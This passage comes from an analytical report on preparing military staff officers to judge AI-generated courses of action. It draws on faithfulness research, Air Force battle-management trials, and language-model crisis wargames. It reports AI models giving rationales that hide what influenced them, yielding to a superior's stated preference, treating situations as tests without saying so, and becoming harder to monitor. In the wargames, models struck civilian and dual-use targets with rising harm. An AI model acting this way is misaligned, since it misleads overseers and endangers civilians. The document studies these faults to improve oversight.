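Staffs have very little to check a strategic plan against. Suppose a tool recommends moving fighter squadrons to a region to deter an attack, and no attack comes. Either the move worked or the enemy never intended to attack, and nobody can rerun the year to find out which. There is also no neutral way to score a plan. In *Trust but Verify*, a US Air Force officer's study of language models in military decisions, Perry (2026) asks whether a model should consider long-term geopolitical consequences or only short-term tactical gains. That is a policy question, which no test result could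 answer. Strategic staffs therefore have the most reason to ask a tool to explain its recommendations, even though they have the fewest ways to check its explanations.

### Written rationales and the research on faithfulness

The most common explanation is a written rationale. COA-GPT includes one in a field of its template. Wood and colleagues report that Palantir advertises a data platform, MetaConstellation, whose users can ask in plain English for clarification of its outputs. Staffs can check a rationale as they would any other argument for a plan, but it is a faithful explanation only if it describes what produced the output.

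Suppose the rationale for a northern route is that it avoids the enemy's artillery. That may be true, and a good reason to go north, even if the model actually chose the route because an example in its prompt went north. The difference matters when the artillery moves. If the rationale was faithful, meaning it gave the model's actual reason, the tool should now propose another route. If not, the tool may keep proposing the same route with a new justification.

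Davies and Bearman describe three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The model may have settled on its answer early, so the text only justifies it. The model may need to write the text to compute the answer, even though the words do not describe the computation. Or the wording may carry information in a hidden code. No single test detects all three, and most published numbers concern the first.

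Researchers usually test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint that points to one of the answers, such as a remark that an expert favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, though both models are now old.

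Young (2026) ran the same kind of test in *Lie to Me* on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The test used 498 questions and six kinds of hint over 41,832 runs. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 39.7 per cent of those cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did, so a staff cannot assume that a bigger model gives a more accurate account of how it reached its answer.

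When one of Young's hints appealed to the models' tendency to agree with people, the models acknowledged it 53.9 per cent of the time. A planner in a headquarters could create the same situation by typing that the general likes the southern option, and the model's rationale for going south may never mention the general.

Young also counted keywords and found signs that the models had acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. He suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave most things out. In either case, an officer who reads only the answer would usually not learn of the hint. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

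Even an accurate chain of thought may not show which of its steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step affected the final answer in small Qwen3 models solving mathematics problems. They restarted the model 50 times from every step of a solution and counted how often it reached the same answer. They called a step consequential if it changed that proportion by more than ten percentage points. In the smallest model, with extended reasoning mode off, only about 2 per cent of steps were consequential.

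In one solution, two sentences raised the possibility of an error. One made no difference, while the other led the model to a misplaced point, and the chance that it would give its eventual answer rose from about 52 to 94 per cent. Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text alone. On problems like those in the main data, even the best model scored only a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Specially trained models did better, but on correct solutions they still reached only 10 to 20 per cent of that maximum.

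Those judges were AI models and the subject was mathematics, so officers reading about tactics might do better. But a staff officer who tries to pick out the key sentence in a page of machine reasoning has much the same task.

Du and colleagues also gave a model 100 stories about personal conflicts, chosen because readers strongly agreed that the narrator was in the wrong. The model sided with the narrator 37 per cent of the time without a hint, and 95 per cent of the time when the prompt hinted that the narrator was not in the wrong. With the hint, the share of responses in which at least one reasoning step measurably affected the answer fell from 58 to 15 per cent.

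Some of the evidence is encouraging. Davies and Bearman cite Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 frontier models and found that the models' explanations of themselves help people predict their behaviour. Du and colleagues found consequential steps in nearly all responses to the hardest problems, where a model has more need to work things out in writing. However, *Opening the Black Box* reports that models sometimes correct a mistake internally but leave the wrong step in the text.

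The most recent models do more of their work without writing it down. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning remains legible. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. A course that teaches officers to judge a plan by the model's chain of thought may go out of date quickly.

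Researchers have therefore tried to translate a model's internal activity directly into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two language models. One turns a snapshot of internal activity into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards them for an accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out something important tends to score badly. With this method, Anthropic found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 was treating a situation as a test without mentioning it in its text. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, only for helping the second model rebuild the snapshot.

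In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that translating a model's internal activity into text was proving feasible, and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. But he said the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A planning staff would also usually need its supplier to run them.

### What other kinds of explanation show and hide

Cited sources are the easiest explanation to check. If a plan cites an engineer report for the strength of a bridge, an officer can open the report. But the citation may still be bad. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that found inaccurate sources and unsupported statements in popular AI search engines. A list of sources also omits any report the tool failed to find. And a source can support a fact in the plan, such as the enemy's position, without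 supporting the decision to attack from the left.

Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to an output. It was a common method in DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, before language models became planning tools. A typical output at the time was a heat map over a photograph, brightest over the pixels that most influenced the label "tank".

Attribution can be exact when the scoring rule is simple. In the earlier example using COA-GPT's published rule, the points for crossings, enemy losses and friendly losses fully and faithfully account for Plan A's lead over Plan B, but they do not explain why a friendly loss should subtract 10 points.

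With a learned model, attribution is an estimate and can mislead. One common method removes each input in turn and records how much the output changes. Suppose a plan needs at least one of two bridges. Removing either one alone barely changes the predicted chance of success, so both get importance scores near zero. An officer who used these scores to decide what to protect would leave out both bridges, even though losing both would end the operation.

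An explanation of what would change the ranking is often more useful to a commander. Plan A loses its 10-point lead if its attack destroys one enemy unit fewer than the simulation predicted, and falls behind Plan B if the attack destroys two fewer. A commander who thinks the simulation could be wrong by two units out of 15 has reason to treat the ranking as close to a tie.

A language model will also answer the question in words, but its answer is one more rationale. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with their own explanations, describes a way to check it. The tester changes the factor identified as decisive in the model's reasoning and sees whether the new output matches what that reasoning implied. A staff could do this with the artillery in the earlier example. Because outputs vary from run to run, the staff would need several runs before and after the change.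 The test covers only the factors the tester thought to change, and it reveals little about two factors that matter only in combination.

Simulation replay lets the staff watch the plan unfold and see which company arrives late and where the losses occur. This suits officers who already know wargames. But a replay reproduces the simulation's assumptions without identifying them. The Swedish program ignores terrain, so its replay would show platoons reaching their positions on time even across a marsh. A replay also shows only one run. If a plan succeeds in 61 runs out of 100, a presenter could show any of the 61 successes, but a staff would probably learn more from one of the 39 failures.

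### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation could make people better at telling good answers from bad ones, or just more likely to accept any answer. To distinguish these effects, an experiment has to include wrong answers and count how often people accept them.

Kim and colleagues had 308 participants answer difficult questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones.

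Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, even compared with having no explanation. That finding comes from only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. If it holds up, better models could remove a warning that readers use, by giving more fluent explanations without contradictions for their wrong answers.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. They recruited high-school graduates to judge AI answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, rather like a staff officer with a plan from another speciality. There were five groups of 25 people. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a small bonus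 for correct judgements.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Rationale for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

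In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a chain of thought accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, and they accepted many more right ones. These results favour the chain of thought more than the paper's conclusion does, which is that chains of thought and one-sided rationales persuade people without informing them. One-sided rationales raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, while arguments for and against lowered it by about seven. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so these differences amount to a handful of judgements and could be due to chance. Asking for the case against a plan is still worth trying because it takes little effort.

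Participants' ratings of the explanations gave a clearer result. They rated 83 per cent of the one-sided rationales as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but only 56.5 per cent of the actual chains of thought, even though a different model had written the rationales after the fact. Anyone evaluating a training course or a tool should therefore be wary of surveys in which officers report that an explanation helped them understand the machine.

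In a more favourable study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust something, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 28.97 per cent and reported confidence by 24.73 per cent. But when a model is usually right, anything that persuades people to follow it will improve their accuracy, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes. Palod and colleagues avoided this problem by making half of the AI's answers wrong.

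Warnings have had mixed results too. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises experiments in which highlighting uncertain words, or withholding the direct answer, made people rely less on wrong answers. These measures often took more time and did not reliably help people follow the right answers and reject the wrong ones. The effect on planning staffs is harder to predict because a mission, unlike an exam problem with one right answer, may have several defensible plans.

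### Explanations or test records

People who want officers to rely on these tools disagree about what would justify it. Some think officers should have an explanation of a plan before they may rely on it. Perry expresses the worry behind this view when he calls language models "brilliant, but opaque" and their reasoning untraceable. His conditions for trust include commanders being able to override, audit and understand the output.

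The best argument for this view is that an explanation might reveal a fault in an individual plan, which a tool's success rate cannot do. A tool that does well on 90 missions out of 100 may still fail on a given mission. If its rationale for a river crossing relies on a bridge that the enemy blew up yesterday, the staff can see the fault.

The opposing view is that a test record is enough, as it is with other equipment. A tank gunner relies on a ballistic computer without being able to derive its calculations, because the gun has hit targets on the range. Human planners cannot fully explain themselves either. Perry cites Gary Klein's research on fire commanders, who size up a familiar situation from experience without working through the alternatives. An officer who decides this way may later give a tidy reason that had little to do with the decision, and colleagues learn from past results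 how much to rely on that officer's judgement. The experiments above partly support this view, since requiring an explanation with every plan could make officers more willing to accept bad plans.

The comparison with equipment is imperfect because a gun does one job, and a firing range can reproduce most of the conditions in which it will do it, while a planning tool is used against a new enemy, on new ground and for a new mission each time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says of AI models in general that nobody can test them in every situation, and that how well results carry over to unfamiliar situations is a central research question. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. However, OpenAI found in a recent study that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. A test record can therefore help an army choose between two tools, even if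 it cannot guarantee how either will perform in the next war.

The comparison with human planners is also imperfect. A commander can question an officer about a hunch, watch the officer's confidence change, and draw on years of experience with the mistakes officers make. A language model can answer follow-up questions too, but the faithfulness research gives little assurance that its answers describe how it produced the plan.

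The disagreement arises partly because people use "explanation" to mean two different things. A commander who asks why the force should cross in the north wants good reasons for crossing there. The staff can supply those from the map, the fuel tables and its own wargame, and whether they are sound does not depend on what happened inside the model. The other kind of explanation is a faithful account of how the tool chose, which helps predict when the tool will choose badly. Test records also help predict this, and at present they are often better evidence.

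How much a staff can rely on an AI tool's track record depends on the level of war. An army could run a route-planning tool on thousands of road moves and learn fairly precisely how often it fails and in what terrain. For a campaign, it can test a tool against many simulated enemies, but the results are only as good as the simulations. For a decision about deterring a war, there will be hardly any record, so a staff that cannot defend the recommendation with its own reasons has no good basis for briefing it.

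## How well machine-generated plans perform, and how they fail

The public test record for machine-generated COAs is short. Much of it comes from three experiments that the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025 under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each experiment, software teams had about two weeks to build a tool for one small part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other weapons during a fight. The Air Force then compared the tools' output with the work of military battle managers who didn't use them. The tools were much faster every time. For course designers, the tools' mistakes matter more than their speed, because officers should practise on the kind of fault they will meet.

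### Speed and errors in DASH-1 and DASH-2

Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, describes the DASH-1 task as working out which actions toward something on the battlefield, such as attacking or resupplying it, are possible, permissible and desirable. With the tools, average decision time fell seven-fold, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions. The colonel in charge said that machine errors were "on par with human error".

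If he meant the error rate, the number of errors still went up. If one option in five is faulty, whoever writes it, a staff that writes ten options has two bad ones to find, while a staff that receives thirty has six. Practice may also account for some of the gain in speed. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the crews first worked through a scenario unaided and then used the tools on a similar one.

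DASH-2, held in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon system for a known target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff took about 16 minutes to write three COAs, while the tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. But not all of the tools' plans would have worked. Claude described the errors as subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

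An error like that is hard to see on paper. For example, a plan might send an aircraft with an optical camera to find a missile launcher under thick cloud. The aircraft would arrive on time and the plan would pass a feasibility check based on fuel and distance, but the crew wouldn't be able to see the launcher.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) sounds more favourable, putting the software's accuracy on a par with human performance. Both accounts can be true, since people also write plans that don't work. The official account also reports that, for one tool, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. One fault therefore caused at least 20 of every 30 invalid recommendations.

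A software fault recurs in every plan it affects, whereas a group of people would be more likely to make several different mistakes. A staff that looks for the odd one out among ten options may miss the fault because most of them share it. Planting one error in one plan therefore trains officers for a different pattern from the one in DASH-2. Some exercises should repeat a single fault in most of the options.

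The number of options makes this harder. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Nobody can read 300 options, so people will read the top of the list. The error rate for all 300 is a poor guide to the first three, whose error rate could be higher or lower. For instance, a tool that ignores cloud cover will overrate every option that relies on an optical camera and move those options towards the top.

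DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), whose reporter watched part of the experiment, describes two further problems. The tools sometimes failed to recognise a particular message, which one battle manager attributed partly to how the Air Force organises its data. The scenario also included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers and space systems. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that the tools suggested options he would not have thought of, but that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. Users are least able to check unfamiliar options, even though these may be the most valuable ones a tool can offer.

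### DASH-3 and the 97 per cent figure

In September 2025, the tools in DASH-3 had to produce what the Air Force calls battle COAs. These start from a weapon matched to a target and add the support it needs, such as refuelling, surveillance or jamming. They still cover much less than the plan a brigade or theatre headquarters writes.

According to DVIDS, AI systems could produce a course of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. People from the US, Canadian and British forces typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options were valid. These figures alone don't justify having staffs stop writing plans and approve the machine's without reading them.

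Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave several reasons for caution when interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took participants outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but they had one hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and cyber. One was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. The equipment data were unclassified approximations, which differed from the figures people use at work. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents beforehand, but people forgot or misremembered them under pressure. The 48 per cent therefore describes people doing unfamiliar work from a new briefing pack. A trained staff doing familiar work would probably do better, though DASH-3 cannot show by how much.

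The 97 per cent also depended on a lot of human work. The company behind the best tool had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. A headquarters would need somebody to do this before each operation and again whenever the data changed, and any mistake would end up in the plans. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people's overall performance. The Air Force did not identify the companies or give an average for all the tools, so an officer whose unit buys one of the others has no figure for how well it performs.

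The simulation could not fully include weather, so people added it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The general's example of a subtle error in DASH-2 involved weather, so the 97 per cent figure does not show that developers had solved that problem. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), but he still regarded them as a risk with language models that have not learned military jargon.

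These limits are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained or tested on and the one it is used in. Classified data, real weather or a briefing pack that nobody has cleaned up could each lower the figure, even though the plans would look as tidy as before.

Even valid COAs need further work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the tools' outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating COAs is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

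Even if 97 per cent of machine-generated plans held up in the field, officers might learn very little from ordinary use about how the tool fails. If faults occurred independently, an officer who reviewed 20 plans would have a 54 per cent chance of seeing no faulty ones.

Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who worked on the experiments, predicts in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* (2026) that people and machines together will outperform either alone. DASH-3's headline figures do not test this because they compare people against software. A school most needs to know how often a crew using the tool approved an invalid plan and how often it rejected a valid one.

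### Chained tools in the 2026 trials

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three functions from the earlier experiments in a trial called MASH. The first tool recommends what to do about a target, the second ranks the weapons that could do it, and the third adds supporting forces (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passes data between them, so each tool can come from a different company.

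Captain Adam Sochia said his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, but could complete five or six in that time with the tools. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said analysis was continuing and early trends showed much faster decisions. Neither account includes an error rate.

A chain of tools needs its own measured error rate, because good results from each tool do not guarantee a good final plan. If each of three tools were right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors that nobody caught, 91 per cent of the final plans would be sound. At 90 per cent per tool, the figure would be 73 per cent. For a full 13-step process with 97 per cent at each step, it would be 67 per cent. Real chains could do better, since a later tool may catch an earlier fault, but a later tool can also hide one. If the first tool mistakes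 a bus depot for a vehicle park, the last will still add tankers and jamming for the attack, and the added detail will make the plan look more complete.

Frost reported that the number and quality of COAs rose in the second week of MASH, as developers changed their software in response to comments. That is a good way to build software. As with COA-GPT, though, what officers learn about one version may not apply to the next.

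Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later Air Force experiment in which the rules of engagement changed while the crews were working. Those rules set out when and how a force may use weapons, so a plan that was acceptable at first might later be forbidden. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The percentage of valid plans will be harder to interpret for such problems, because experts may disagree about which plans are valid.

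Simulated opponents raise a similar difficulty. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that the service does not really know how to include the fog of war in its wargames, and that the same AI tools will explore plans for both the friendly and the enemy side (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). If one model writes both the plan and the enemy's reply, it may overlook the same move twice, and the plan will then pass a wargame it should have failed.

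### Thunderforge and the campaign level

Everything in DASH and MASH happened within hours, whereas a campaign plan runs for weeks or months. The best-known AI project at that level is Thunderforge, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded to Scale AI and its partners in March 2025. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the software drafts operations plans, concept plans and orders, wargames COAs automatically, and compares their advantages, disadvantages and risks. Its first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

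The Indo-Pacific command planned to use its Thunderforge work in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, a command official calls this the command's first use of such online AI tools to help in the exercise. Such an exercise could provide good evidence if someone recorded which faults the staff found and which they missed.

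Thunderforge's supporters can also cite a figure of 36 per cent faster mission analysis. The figure apparently comes from the vendor, Scale AI, and officers should treat it as a vendor's claim unless a testing body publishes the trial behind it. It is also unclear what "faster" means here. If mission analysis used to take ten hours, 36 per cent less time would mean six hours and 24 minutes, while working 36 per cent faster would mean about seven hours and 21 minutes. Under either reading, the figure doesn't measure whether the analysis was right, which matters because mistakes at this step carry through the rest of the plan.

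Scale AI has made larger claims with little evidence. Its paper *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) promises commanders "validated, confidence-bound courses of action" from physics-based simulations. *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), which the company wrote for a European audience, describes agentic systems as already working in US commands but leaves the operational evidence to later papers.

Officers should be able to say what a "confidence-bound" plan leaves out. A physics-based simulation can work out whether a ship will reach a port in time, but not whether the host government will let it in. Running the simulation more times doesn't help, because it explores only the uncertainties that somebody put into the model. In the earlier port example, if every run uses a repair time of 30 days, ten thousand runs will produce nearly the same answer, which may be wrong. A staff might take that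 consistency as a reason for confidence.

*The Agentic Revolution in War* concedes part of this by calling for testing under realistic and adversarial conditions, so that operators understand where real conditions might go beyond those a system was trained for. This is sensible, and a school could ask for the test results before it teaches anyone to use the software.

### Language models in crisis games

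AI tools have hardly any track record in strategic decisions, so researchers put language models in charge of imaginary countries and observe what they choose. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in an air conflict. In each game, six copies of one model played six unnamed nations for 14 turns. Each nation chose three actions per turn from a menu of 30, from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Drinkall ran 30 games with each model, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

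The menu included five strikes on purely civilian targets, among them a hospital and a refugee camp. Such strikes conflict with the principle of distinction, the rule in the law of war that forces must direct attacks only at military targets. Another five were on dual-use targets such as bridges, ports and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. These can be lawful, but only after someone has weighed the military gain against the harm to civilians.

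| Model | Games with any strike on a civilian target | Average civilian strikes per game | Average dual-use strikes per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The rate of attacks on civilians looks very different when counted by game than by action. Six nations each take three actions in each of 14 turns, making 252 actions per game. LLaMA-3.1 attacked civilians in about two-thirds of its games, but with only about 1.4 per cent of its actions. Choosing at random from the menu would have produced about 42 civilian strikes per game. The models were clearly avoiding civilian targets most of the time, but they still broke the rule against attacking civilians, which allows no exceptions.

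The dual-use column may be the more important one for training. Most officers would notice a plan to bomb a hospital, at least if the plan identified it as one. They are more likely to overlook a strike on a power station, which looks like an ordinary military target even when nobody has judged whether attacking it is justified. All three models chose dual-use targets far more often than civilian ones, and they did not differ significantly from one another.

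Drinkall also gave each kind of civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of expected civilian deaths, based on past attacks. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Because these values were fixed, the rise means the models chose more harmful kinds of target as the game went on. The death figures are rough, since each comes from only three historical cases, but the average rose for all three models. A staff that checks a tool's first proposal carefully and then skims the revisions would therefore be checking less carefully as the risk rose.

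The experiment has weaknesses, most of which Drinkall acknowledges. Half the actions on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged violence. No human players took part, so nobody knows whether officers would have done better in the same game. The three models are now old, and their exact rates probably do not apply to current ones. The finding that models differed under identical conditions is the most likely to last. The gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 in civilian strikes was statistically significant, whereas the region made no significant difference. A ministry that changes the model inside a planning tool may therefore change its legal risks, even if the interface stays the same.

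Earlier studies were narrower. Drinkall adapted the game from Rivera and colleagues, who in 2024 scored how far language models escalated simulated crises. Scale AI's 2025 foreign-policy benchmark tested whether models preferred escalation or cooperation in 400 written scenarios, but separate questions cannot show how choices change over 14 turns. Also in 2025, Mavi and colleagues measured how often models refused unlawful targeting orders. That is useful to know, but few staff officers will type an unlawful order, and they are more likely to make a lawful request and get a doubtful target back.

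Drinkall also cites a hypothesis by Emery that highly abstract, computer-assisted wargames lead human players to escalate more because the games hide the human suffering. If Emery is right, the ranked list could also encourage escalation, because an officer choosing between option 4 and option 7 has less reason to think about a railway station full of people than one who has had to plan the attack on it.

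### Which officer can catch which fault

A general reader would miss most of these faults, but the relevant specialist would notice them if they saw the plan in time. A small headquarters may have no weather officer or lawyer, and would have to send the plan to a headquarters that does. The examples in the table are invented. A fault marked "Expected" follows from how the tools work but was not reported in the trials above.

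| Failure | What it looks like on the page | Who is placed to notice | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment that does not suit the conditions | An aircraft with an optical camera searches under thick cloud | Weather officer, or the intelligence officer who assigns sensors | DASH-2 |
| Missed message | The plan uses an airfield that closed an hour ago | Operations officer on watch | DASH-2 |
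| One fault in many options | Eight of ten options refuel from a tanker that is under repair | Air refuelling planner; comparing the options will not reveal it | DASH-2 |
| Misuse of another service's equipment | A destroyer defends an area that its radar cannot cover | Liaison officer from that service | Expected |
| Fault passed along a chain of tools | A complete strike package, with tankers and jamming, attacks a bus depot | Intelligence officer who can check what the target is | Expected |
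| Hidden assumption | The port opens on day 30 in every option | Logistics officer and engineer | Expected |
| Convenient enemy | The plan has a high chance of success, and the enemy never changes its route | Intelligence officer who plays the enemy in the wargame | Simulation studies |
| Scoring rule at odds with the commander's intent | The top plan arrives a day earlier and loses twice as many units | Chief of staff, then the commander | Published scoring rules |
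| Doubtful target | A power station appears as a "supply node", with no estimate of civilian harm | Legal adviser | Crisis games |
| Drift over revisions | The first version attacks a bridge and the sixth a crowded railway station | Legal or political adviser who has kept the first version | Crisis games |
| Distribution shift | Nothing unusual: a tidy plan for an enemy or region absent from the tests | Regional specialist who has seen the test record | Expected |

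## Choosing what officers should learn about machine learning

Without knowing any machine learning, a weather officer can notice that an optical camera won't see through cloud. But the officer needs some knowledge of the software to realise that its other nine options probably have the same fault, and that ten more might as well.

How much officers need to know about machine learning depends on what they must do with a machine-generated COA. The table lists a suggested minimum for five roles.

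| Role | What the officer does with a machine-generated COA | The least the officer must know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commander | Adopts, changes or rejects it, and accepts the risk | A ranking depends on trade-offs that someone else may have set. A success rate counts simulated battles against one particular enemy. |
| Planner | Enters the mission and guidance, compares the options and briefs one | How wording and attached documents change the plan. Why a second run may give a different plan. Where the tool discards options. |
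| Intelligence officer | Supplies the picture of the enemy and judges how the enemy would respond | How the simulated enemy behaves. How the real enemy differs from those in training and tests. How a false report could affect the plan. |
| Legal adviser | Reviews the targets and the use of force | A label such as "supply node" may be text that nobody has checked. The score may leave out civilian harm. A new model may propose different kinds of target. |
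| Instructor | Builds exercises around it and marks students' work | Everything above, plus how to rerun a demonstration after a software update and how to read a test report. |

Legal advisers also have to think about what they type into a language model. The Air Force JAG Corps' *Large Language Models*, written for the service's lawyers, advises users to find out how a provider may use their prompts and asks military lawyers to be especially careful because of their professional duties.

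### Roles in the official schemes

Congress told the US Department of Defense (DoD) to write a strategy for teaching service members about AI, and listed topics that included software coding, neural networks, bias and ethics. The resulting DoD *AI Education Strategy* (2020) divides the whole workforce into six groups according to what people do with AI. Most staff officers belong to the "Employ AI" group of end users, who should be able to interpret a tool's output and identify questionable results. That is the right aim, but the group also includes pilots, nurses and mechanics, and the strategy leaves the services to define what counts as a questionable result in each job.

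Generals belong to the "Lead AI" category. Their duties include being inspired by AI and inspiring the organisation. Their three learning outcomes cover ethical use, leadership vision and spotting new applications, but not questioning a tool's recommendation.

*A DOD Education Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Williams, 2020) includes a table of roles that comes closer to what commanders need. Williams, an Air Force major, adapted it from a national commission before the official strategy appeared. One category covers leaders such as battalion commanders, who should understand how AI reaches decisions in the setting where they use it and where its errors come from. But the table classes intelligence analysts as end users who need only to operate the software, and an analyst who has to judge a simulated enemy needs to know more than that.

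The 2020 strategy prioritized training for senior leaders and the teams that build or buy AI, and planned to train end users as their tools arrived. The tools then arrived quickly. The Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) set out to give AI models to all three million of the department's personnel. According to the department's digital and AI office (CDAO), more than 1.6 million people used GenAI.mil in its first six months.

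The department has also defined specialist jobs. DoD CIO's *Cyber Workforce Management* records that 11 data and AI work roles were approved in September 2022, and a list from DoD (2026) includes an AI test and evaluation specialist and an AI risk and ethics specialist. A planning staff could ask these specialists for help with a test report, but the role definitions don't cover what the planners themselves should know.

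Newer plans offer a little more for ordinary users. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce* promises basic AI literacy for everyone. People in AI roles, or seeking them, are to demonstrate skill rather than just complete courses, but a planner who uses a COA tool every day may not count as having an AI role. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) orders every Marine to take a short online awareness course, which is meant to motivate them to keep experimenting with AI and so work faster. That may encourage people to use the tools, but a planning course also has to teach them when to stop and check the output.

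The syllabus below covers the minimums in the table. Most of the demonstrations need only a whiteboard, printed sheets or an ordinary chatbot, so a school can run them before it has access to a military tool.

### Scoring rules

An officer who treats a tool's ranking of courses of action as a measurement will not think to ask what the tool counted. An instructor can show the problem using COA-GPT's published scoring rule, which deducts ten points for retreating over a bridge. The instructor removes that penalty and asks the class to find the highest score possible without fighting.

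One answer is to drive a single scout back and forth. If every eastward crossing counts, 22 crossings earn 220 points. Plan A in the earlier example earned 210 and lost eight units. Search software could find the same loophole and rank the scout plan first.

To check that students have understood, the instructor can show them Plans A and B, with A ranked first, and ask which number they would want from the supplier. A good answer is the penalty for losing a friendly unit, because B would rank first if that penalty were above 12 points. A student who asks to see "the algorithm" probably needs another example.

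### Training data and distribution shift

General-purpose models are trained on whatever text is available, which includes few real war plans because most are secret. Benjamin Jensen, who teaches at Marine Corps University, jokes in CSIS's *Building a Brain of the Army Through Professional Military Education* that most models were trained on more data about the Kardashian family than about the corps commanders of the Second World War. He wants schools to collect students' best plans and train models on them. Officers who used such a model would need to know that it had learned from plans instructors graded highly, which may differ from plans that work in war.

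As a demonstration, students can ask a chatbot to plan the Union defence at Gettysburg, then give it the same ground and forces with every name changed and the map rotated. If the plans for the disguised battle are clearly worse over several runs, the original plans probably drew partly on published accounts of Gettysburg.

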